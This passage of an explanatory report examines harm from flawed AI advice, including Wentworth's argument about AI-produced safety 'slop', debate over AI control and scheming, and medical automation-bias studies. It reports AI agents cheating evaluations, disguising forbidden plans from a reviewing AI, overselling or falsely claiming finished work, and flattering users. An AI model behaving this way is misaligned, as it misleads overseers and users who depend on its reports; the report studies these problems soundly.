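The table applies the three questions to each document. Entries for the older schemes are based on their main headings or scenarios, which may not reflect everything in the text. "Not separately" means that a document might cover the case under a broader heading but doesn't single it out.

| Document | A place for the misled person? | An existential danger? | Research attached? |
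|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2016 | No | Not separately | Not separately |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018 | Partly, under the relationship between AI and human | Not separately | Not separately |
| Sotala, 2018 | Partly, where people follow a confined AI | Yes, as a takeover | Not separately |
| *Threat Model Literature Review*, 2022 | Partly, in Christiano's Part I | Yes, but "less believable" without power-seeking | Only as part of alignment |
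| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Partly, under organisational risks | Not separately | Not separately |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Partly, under "worse than expected" | Not separately | Not separately |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Split between mistakes and misalignment | Severe harm from mistakes judged very unlikely | Yes if the AI knows it is wrong, otherwise no |
| Company safety frameworks, 2025 | No | No | No, tests cover dangerous capabilities |
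| Chin, 2025 | No | No | Only general measures |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Split among several topics | Failures could be very large in scale | Reviews evidence and sets no research plan |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026 | Mentioned, then placed under sociotechnical risk | Possible, with further argument | General safeguards, such as limits on access |

Most of these documents cover some part of the problem, so the charge of systematic neglect is too strong if it means that nobody thought of it. But no document does all three of the things that full coverage would require, which are to give the misled person a separate category, to treat the result as an existential danger in its own right, and to attach research to it. In the documents that take the existential outcome most seriously, the AI usually ends up in power. Documents that take honest error seriously usually describe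 less than existential harm.

Many schemes sort risks by what went wrong with the AI or by who was to blame, and either approach captures only half of harm through advice. Sorting by blame is also difficult because the person who acted on the advice may have done nothing people would normally call wrong.

### What experts think

In 2021 Clarke, with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. The three asked respondents which scenario would most likely be responsible if AI caused an existential catastrophe. The named options were a superintelligence that takes over, the two parts of Christiano's story, war and misuse, and respondents could also assign some probability to other scenarios. Flawed advice was not a named option, so anyone worried mainly about it would have had to choose Part I or "other". Respondents disagreed considerably,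 and most were very uncertain about their estimates.

The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues offered far more choice. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The experts had 24 categories to consider, from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery, a member of the study's core team, and his colleagues had built out of 74 existing frameworks. Three of these are particularly relevant here:

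- **Overreliance and unsafe use** covers misplaced trust in AI, including in a medical emergency. It also covers emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties.
- **Loss of human agency and autonomy** covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control.
- **AI pursuing its own goals** covers systems that act against human goals or values, possibly by using deception or seeking power.

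The experts gave the third category about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue, and a 9% chance if governments and companies adopt pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Overreliance ranked only 20th for severity, so it looks like a much smaller problem.

However, the difference in the chance of catastrophe may be quite small. With pragmatic measures in place, all 24 risks still had a chance above 5%, and only five had a chance above 10%. Overreliance, loss of agency and false information were not among those five, so each must lie between about 5% and 10%, within a few percentage points of the 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. On these figures, it would be hard to justify a large research programme for one of these risks and almost nothing for the others, unless one is much easier to reduce or much more likely to be permanent.

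The study can't show whether any of these risks is existential, because it covers only five years and its definition of catastrophe includes losses the world could survive. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. This is a reason to distrust the absolute probabilities more than the comparison between them.

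Overreliance ranked higher, at 8th, among the experts' top concerns, perhaps partly because different people were answering. Experts rated a risk's severity only if they claimed relevant knowledge, which 111 did for overreliance, while all 272 could choose it as a concern. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their field, or that they care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. They also acknowledge that the scale's thresholds may be easier to picture for a cyberattack than for gradual social change.

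The experts' written comments partly support the second suggestion. One argued that overreliance develops silently and reinforces itself, so institutions would find it extremely difficult to reverse. Another thought the main trouble with current systems is that they are nearly accurate, so people gradually lose their suspicion and then trust them even when they make very large errors. A third expected loss of agency to be highly neglected over the next five years, although these might be the years when people could still prevent the worst of it. These are individual opinions, but they describe slow or hidden damage that a count of deaths by 2030 would probably miss.

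The wording of the categories may also have lowered the rating for overreliance, because that category covers both lonely people growing attached to chatbots and a government following a flawed plan. An expert who thought of the first would reasonably give a lower severity rating than one who thought of the second.

The epidemic plan would be hard to place in this taxonomy because it could fit any of six categories. Its false assumption could count as false information or as a lack of capability. If training had taught the AI to write plans that please officials, the plan could count as AI pursuing its own goals, since that category includes reward hacking. The officials' failure to spot the false assumption could count as overreliance, or as a lack of transparency, which the taxonomy defines to include the inability to identify and correct errors. If the cabinet had stopped making real decisions,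 the case would count as loss of agency.

Saeri and colleagues recognise that their categories overlap and that not every catastrophe fits neatly into one. Adding the ratings together wouldn't correct for this. The sum would be too high if some experts counted a case like the epidemic under both false information and overreliance, as they may have done. Others may have left it out of each because they thought it belonged in the other, which would make the sum too low. The experts would have to rate the whole sequence as a single risk, from the wrong answer to the decision someone makes because of it.

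## Could flawed AI safety research be a greater danger than a scheming AI?

Flawed safety research could be the greater danger if superintelligence is as dangerous as many safety researchers believe and companies rely on earlier AIs to make it safe. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the typical route to disaster starts when a company trusts a flawed safety plan from its AI. He was criticising AI control, a field that develops safety measures meant to work even if an AI deliberately tries to subvert them.

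Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of his argument. AIs have often produced convincing but flawed work in areas where work is hard to check. It is harder to say whether this is more dangerous than scheming, because that depends on how deadly superintelligence would be and what companies would do without the flawed advice.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth divides the future of AI into two stages. First come AIs of roughly human ability that can transform research. Superintelligence comes later, and he thinks it will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people solve some hard technical problems before building it. His story then runs as follows:

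1. A company builds an early powerful AI and finds that it greatly speeds up research.
2. The company's safety team asks the AI how to make superintelligence safe.
3. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first glance.
4. The team can't safely test the answer, because the real test would be to build a superintelligence.
5. The team has worked only on the safety of weaker systems, so it has little experience to judge by. It concludes that the problem is solved.
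6. The company adopts the plan and lets its AI improve itself further. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late.

Wentworth illustrates the third step with AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like this, but someone who has never seen one has no obvious reason to doubt the pictures. The mistake can be found by looking at a real chick, but nobody will be able to examine a real superintelligence before having to make one safe.

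Wentworth's story is a case of harm through advice, but it also ends in something very like a takeover by a later AI. It therefore describes a different route to takeover, in which the AI that gave the advice did not have the goal of taking over.

In one variant, the early AI is sycophantic and invents clever arguments that the safety team's favourite idea will work. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack the researcher's own proposal or to prove it sound. Wentworth expects this to produce arguments with subtle and lethal loopholes, because finding an argument that satisfies a few particular researchers is much easier than solving the problem.

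In a third variant, someone examines the AI with good tools and concludes that it isn't scheming. The finding may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the AI's safety plan will work. Even if the ministries that released the soil bacterium had received the same assurance about their AI, the harvests would still have failed.

Some of his other variants depend less on advice. For example, a company's leaders might want a safety team only for show, or a large organisation might simplify a sound plan until it no longer works. Better answers from the AI wouldn't help much in either case.

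### What the claim rests on

Wentworth says many researchers put the risk of doom from AI at between 2% and 20% because that is roughly how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for early scheming, but he expects most of the total risk to come from stronger AI that nobody has worked out how to make safe.

Whether flawed safety research is a greater danger than a scheming AI depends on how likely early scheming is to succeed, and on how often flawed research leads to disaster in the futures where it doesn't. If early scheming has a 10% chance of success, flawed research is the greater danger only if it leads to disaster in more than about 11% of the remaining futures. If the chance is 20%, that threshold rises to a quarter.

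Wentworth thinks the true share is high because he believes that superintelligence is deadly by default, that people have no idea how to change this, and that companies will go ahead once they have an answer that looks right. Someone who expects superintelligence to be fairly easy to make safe, or who expects companies to stop when they are unsure, could accept every step of his story as possible and still think it unlikely.

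The claim also depends on a low estimate of the risk from early scheming. Wentworth suggested that scheming might not be the main obstacle because reading an AI's written reasoning might still be enough to expose a plot, AIs might not scheme by default, or they might fail to cooperate with one another. About eight months after his original argument, he wrote that he expected early scheming to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix, that his main critic expected the opposite, and that they had never properly debated the question.

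### Why work on scheming anyway?

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, called Wentworth's argument a reasonable account of the limits of control, but said it didn't persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, would be useful in almost any future. He acknowledged that he had not justified in detail a numerical estimate of control's importance.

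Shlegeris also argues that the two problems make each other worse. He thinks slop is probably much harder to fix if the AIs are also scheming. A schemer could presumably hide a deliberate flaw among the ordinary ones, and reviewers used to sloppy work might not suspect anything. He also points out that people will find it easier to act cautiously if they aren't dealing with an escaped AI at the same time.

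Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that perhaps a third of the risk comes from AIs that scheme before people hand safety research over to AI, and two-thirds from what happens later. This partly supports Wentworth's view that early schemers are the smaller part of the risk. But the later two-thirds would also include scheming by stronger AIs, so it isn't an estimate of the danger from flawed research alone. Greenblatt would still put more effort into early schemers, because he thinks they are easier to work on.

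Greenblatt has moved toward Wentworth's view of how likely early scheming is. In October 2024, he put the chance at about 4% for an AI significantly more capable than Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in spring 2026. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance that AIs scheme before they can fully automate AI research. Christiano is more worried about the near term.

### Would success on other problems show that an AI is reliable?

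One of Wentworth's readers objected that people would also test these AIs on problems whose answers they can check. If an AI elegantly solves long-standing puzzles in physics or biology, it seems odd to expect its safety research to be rubbish.

Wentworth expects this combination because training reliably rewards correct answers only where graders can check them. The same AI could therefore become accurate in mathematics but merely persuasive about safety. Wentworth thought this was already visible in early 2025, when AIs did their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions and produced more slop on tasks that were harder to check.

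Another reader said that an AI as good at safety research as he was would surely recognize its own slop. Wentworth replied that having an ability doesn't guarantee using it. A language model trained to predict human text might be able to write like an excellent researcher, but if the prompt calls for a mediocre researcher's work, it will predict that, without working out what a better researcher would write. Something in training would have to make the model use its ability, and Wentworth sees no reason to assume that anything will.

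His answer still allows success in other fields to count as evidence. An AI that reasons well about physics will probably avoid many of the safety errors that a weaker one would make. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, and the AI's reputation gives people less reason to look for them, as it did with the epidemic plan.

### Demski's proposal to reduce slop

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, took up Wentworth's argument. Safety researchers often keep an idea private if it could also make AI more capable. Demski argues that ideas for reducing slop may be an exception, because researchers who want safer AI and those who want more powerful AI both want AI to make fewer mistakes.

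He had been asking AI models for help with his own mathematics. They would produce plausible proofs that, on close reading, assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him briefly, and he took longer to see through the proofs from OpenAI's o1. The models were improving in general, but they still seemed to give a convincing answer over a correct one whenever the two conflicted.

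Demski wants AI to apply what it knows in every relevant context, correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He suggests borrowing ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved.

Demski's example is a technique that makes a model use its knowledge consistently. In one future, the inventor keeps this technique secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a model called GPT-7 produces such a convincing argument for an inadequate set of safety measures that everyone adopts them, and humanity dies out soon afterwards. In the other future, the inventor publishes the technique, and GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically. AI then advances faster but more safely. Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good.

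A commenter objected that "AI that produces slop" is almost the same as AI that doesn't work very well. If so, reducing slop just means building more capable AI, and any technique that brings forward useful help with safety will bring forward dangerous AI by the same amount. On this view, safety researchers could get less slop by simply waiting six months. The commenter also asked why an AI that produces flawed safety ideas would produce working ideas for improving itself.

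Demski's answer to the last question is that people can quickly test whether a change immediately improves an AI, so they can discard the many bad ideas and keep the few that work. The long-term effects of a change are much harder to test. Greenblatt makes a compatible point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, describing research on improving AI as "pretty verifiable", with various metrics that AIs can raise step by step. An AI could therefore be good at making its successors more powerful but poor at making them safe, even if it has no preference between the two.

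Demski explains why slop is worse than ordinary weakness by picturing an AI's abilities as a landscape with the easiest tasks at the centre. An AI that extrapolates poorly performs well up to a certain distance from the centre, then fails abruptly, as if at a cliff edge. People test it near the centre and assume that its competence continues further out, and the AI's assessment of itself may contain the same error. If it extrapolated better, its work would get worse gradually, which would give people some warning.

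This is a good reply to the claim that slop is only another word for weakness, because an AI that fails visibly is less likely to mislead anyone. But it doesn't remove the downside of speeding AI up. Demski compares the world to a reckless teenager who is always running near cliffs. Magic shoes would make the teenager faster but also improve his reactions and even his wisdom. Demski would hand them over if he cared more about the teenager reaching adulthood than about how long he stayed a teenager. Another commenter was unconvinced, arguing that time is precious and that anyone looking for a reason to race ahead can already find plenty.

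The first commenter also doubted that the slop would make much difference. He argued that whether an early AI gave a convincing wrong answer or said "I don't know", it would have failed to solve the problem, and people would build superintelligence anyway. He added that some people already believe they have solved alignment without help from AI.

Demski accepted that his position depends partly on whether the leading companies would care if their own AI thought it was unsafe to proceed. If they are too confident to care, he agrees that researchers shouldn't share such ideas with them. The same condition applies to Wentworth's story, because bad advice causes the disaster only if the company would have stopped, or at least slowed down, after receiving good advice.

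### What a proof checker can settle

Demski's trouble with AI mathematics is out of date, because AI now proves important theorems. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules and reject the proof if any step fails, however persuasively it is written. One of Demski's colleagues predicted that an upcoming model would write proofs whose flaws Demski couldn't find without a team of mathematicians. Demski replied that he would ask for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model couldn't supply one.

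Some of Wentworth's readers hoped to use the same method for AI safety. It would help with part of the problem. A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to decide whether the theorem establishes what they need. For instance, a company might have a flawless proof that its AI will never send a certain type of command, and then discover that the AI can do the same damage another way.

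In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call tasks with clear standards of success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They think safety research has more of these than research on making AI more capable, because nobody can safely observe what a powerful AI does when it has a real chance to cause serious harm. Researchers have to test something else and judge how far the results apply to that situation.

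In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith notes that much safety research consists of experiments and looks like normal science, which humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating. He is more worried about some other kinds of safety research, which may be especially hard to judge.

Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests making up for an AI's weak research judgement by letting it try many ideas, filtering the findings and asking AIs to replicate the most interesting ones many times. Even if AIs never learn good judgement, he expects them to free human researchers from most of the engineering.

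Replication is a good defence against lucky results, but it is less effective against a mistake that every attempt would repeat. Wentworth made this point in reply to the idea of asking an AI the same question in different words. If the mistake is a natural one to make, or if most human experts make it too, the AI may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Experiments on AI-run safety research

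Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a test of this kind of research from April 2026. The task was to get the best performance out of a strong model when only a weaker one was available to teach it. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

score = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student's full ability − weak teacher)

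Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours combined, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production.

The AI agents had found a method that greatly raised the score, but the score was a poor predictor of how the method would perform elsewhere. Anthropic could discover this by trying the method in production. In Wentworth's story, the equivalent test would be releasing a superintelligence.

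A larger study is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty. For each problem, five agents read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per trial. The agents could see their scores and build on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

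The leading methods reduced all ten problems, even on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems that people had tried, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

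In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The trial is a small-scale example of what Wentworth says every generation of AI will have to do for the next.

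Sycophancy, unsupported claims and hidden uncertainty all contribute to slop, so AI-run research can already reduce some of the slop that people know how to measure. This is good evidence for Demski's programme, and it counts against a sweeping version of Wentworth's argument in which safety research done by AI would be worthless from the start. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, and that agents can't work on a failure that nobody can yet test for.

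The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent retested the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheats became a reported result. This is reassuring about deliberate rule-breaking under close monitoring, but the 2.4% doesn't include cheating the monitor missed or honest misreadings of what a result meant.

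### What reviewers miss

Evidence about work without a clear score comes more from personal experience. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He thought AIs were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where results were hard to check.

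In one case, Greenblatt asked AIs to build a set of questions that a model could answer only by working through several steps. The questions accidentally gave away the answer to one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately.

On another project, several AIs worked on the same problem in parallel, and Greenblatt had a further AI combine their approaches. One of the original AIs had got a much better score than the others by blatantly cheating. The AI doing the merging knew this and said so when he asked, but it hadn't thought to flag it, so he wasted time refining the combined version.

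Using a second AI as a reviewer helped somewhat, but reviewers often believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. They could also rank the work in the wrong order, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This setup is close to Wentworth's variant in which an AI reviews its own proposal, and the results suggest that a fresh copy of the AI isn't a fully independent check.

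AI reviewers may be more useful for finding faults than for declaring a plan sound. In an older online discussion of AI research assistants, one participant noted that an assistant that is too pessimistic about a safety proposal will, at worst, make a researcher spend a lot of time looking for a problem that isn't there. An assistant that is too optimistic could do far more damage.

Greenblatt's account is one person's experience, not a controlled study, and newer models have since replaced the ones he describes. He also gives AIs unusually hard tasks and lets them work alone for long periods. He estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, on work as hard for the models of that time as his was for the ones he was using. But planning how to make superintelligence safe is a task where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly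 as hard as producing it, and he thought similar behaviour would very probably persist on tasks of that kind.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more reassuring about human oversight. It argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and need help mainly because the records are so long. Greenblatt's examples mostly fit this view. He could understand the flaws once he found them, but he often had to ask the right question first.

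He doesn't think the models he used were scheming. He thinks they behaved as they did because training rewards appearing to succeed, which leaves them with something like motivated reasoning. But he warns that the same training could eventually produce schemers, or lead to a takeover much as Christiano described. If he is right, reducing slop and preventing scheming overlap a good deal, and Wentworth and Shlegeris are partly disagreeing about two stages of the same problem.

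Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' figures on how models handle impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they may be more relevant to an early AI given a safety problem beyond its abilities, since it too would be under pressure to produce something that looks like an answer.

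### How sound studies can support a wrong conclusion

A company deciding whether to release a new AI has to combine many pieces of research into one judgement about its safety. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement can be badly wrong even if every study reports its findings and their uncertainty correctly.

Suppose that ten studies all indicate that a new AI isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and the 20% is the chance that the theory is wrong, then the chance that all ten are misleading is still 20%. A reviewer who read each study carefully and found no mistakes could still underestimate this risk by a factor of about two million by assuming that the studies are independent.

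Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be worse when AI does the work. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may share blind spots. They can also produce far more research than people have time to examine, and they may make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

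Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. But if a safety assessment is mistaken, a company may release a dangerous AI before anyone can correct the mistake.

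This argument is about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers would approve a flawed assessment, but they propose ways to find out. In one, a team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. In another, non-experts use AI to judge work that experts can check, so researchers can compare the non-experts' judgments with the right answer. Experiments like these could show how often careful people accept convincing but flawed safety research, which is the most important evidence missing from Wentworth's argument.

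## Do people act on wrong AI advice?

People often act on wrong AI advice, even when they are experts who know that AI makes mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong suggestions and measured the effect on their diagnoses. But many of these trials are small, and people who get mostly good advice from an AI often do better than people who get none.

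### How often is the advice wrong?

No single error rate covers all AI advice, because the rate depends so much on the question. A more useful figure is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, because it can result from declining nearly every question.

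The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If it guesses wrongly on half of the other 40, its hallucination rate is 50%, but a quarter of its 80 answers are wrong. If it guesses wrongly on only two, the rate is 5%, and about one answer in 30 is wrong. The benchmark is also hard, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. In September the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of it right, according to Artificial Analysis.

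### Do people notice?

Concern that people will trust machines too much predates chatbots. Planes with autopilots still crashed, partly because crews grew complacent. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use automated aids and found that they treat an aid's output as a substitute for gathering information and thinking it through. *Black Box Warning*, a medical review, quotes Skitka and her co-authors as saying that automated cues seem to make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". Researchers now distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert.

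*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found very large errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
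|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and doctors would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

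A 2025 trial in Pakistan came closer to the way people use chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free suggestions, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points on average.

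Every doctor in that trial had access to AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that they would. Correct advice greatly improved accuracy, while wrong advice lowered it well below the level without AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, likewise reports that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it.

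Some of this apparent deference is coincidence, because doctors and AIs find the same cases difficult. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 voice consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but doctors could see them only in some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis about 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study this small.

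The Spanish doctors also did better with the AI overall, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the tool. The doctors without AI also weren't allowed to look anything up, which favored the AI in the comparison.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to the view that automation bias is mostly a product of uninterested participants. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, but five of those recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists used an AI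 and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, many of them mild. The cardiologists usually caught these errors, and made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

This is a good reason to distrust the experiments with online workers. The mammogram study and the Pakistani trial are harder to dismiss, because their participants were doctors doing something close to their job. Computer errors also affect real treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

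In one experiment, military trainees followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. As a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 9.0% and 3.9%.

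The cadets' training in warfare and AI may explain the difference. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI could also explain it. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, though some people may have been sure of their first answer. Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's output, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly identified the plane as civilian.

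### Do warnings and explanations help?

A warning about a particular answer seems to help more than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial, much like the Pakistani one, in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the averaged output of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

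The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. That was presumably fairly easy here, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. The traffic light would help less with an error that all the models share.

Explanations of AI advice have mixed effects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. But the same review links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find very reassuring. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

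The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took a little more work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Better AI could make people less careful. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of the mistakes, so that 2% of cases end in an unnoticed error. If a better AI is wrong in only 4% of cases, but its users become less careful and catch only 40% of the mistakes, unnoticed errors rise to 2.4% of cases. With these error rates, the better AI is safer only if its users catch more than half of its mistakes.

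### Does flattery change decisions?

AI models flatter people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. The models also said the writer was not at fault in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

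Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a franker one. Those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on ratings like these will reward the worse advice.

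An experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides contrary evidence. It gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants stated their initial leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI, an especially sycophantic one or neither, and then decided. The ordinary AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Even the especially sycophantic AI didn't push people further apart than having no conversation.

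Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% wrongly expected the ordinary AI to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Their participants enjoyed the especially sycophantic version less and found it less useful, so there may be a limit to how much flattery people want.

The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with none. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than no advice. The task also matters, because an AI has a good deal of information about investing, but in a quarrel between friends it has only one friend's account. A minister's question about a favourite policy falls in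 between, since the AI may have the relevant research but depends on the minister's description of the situation.

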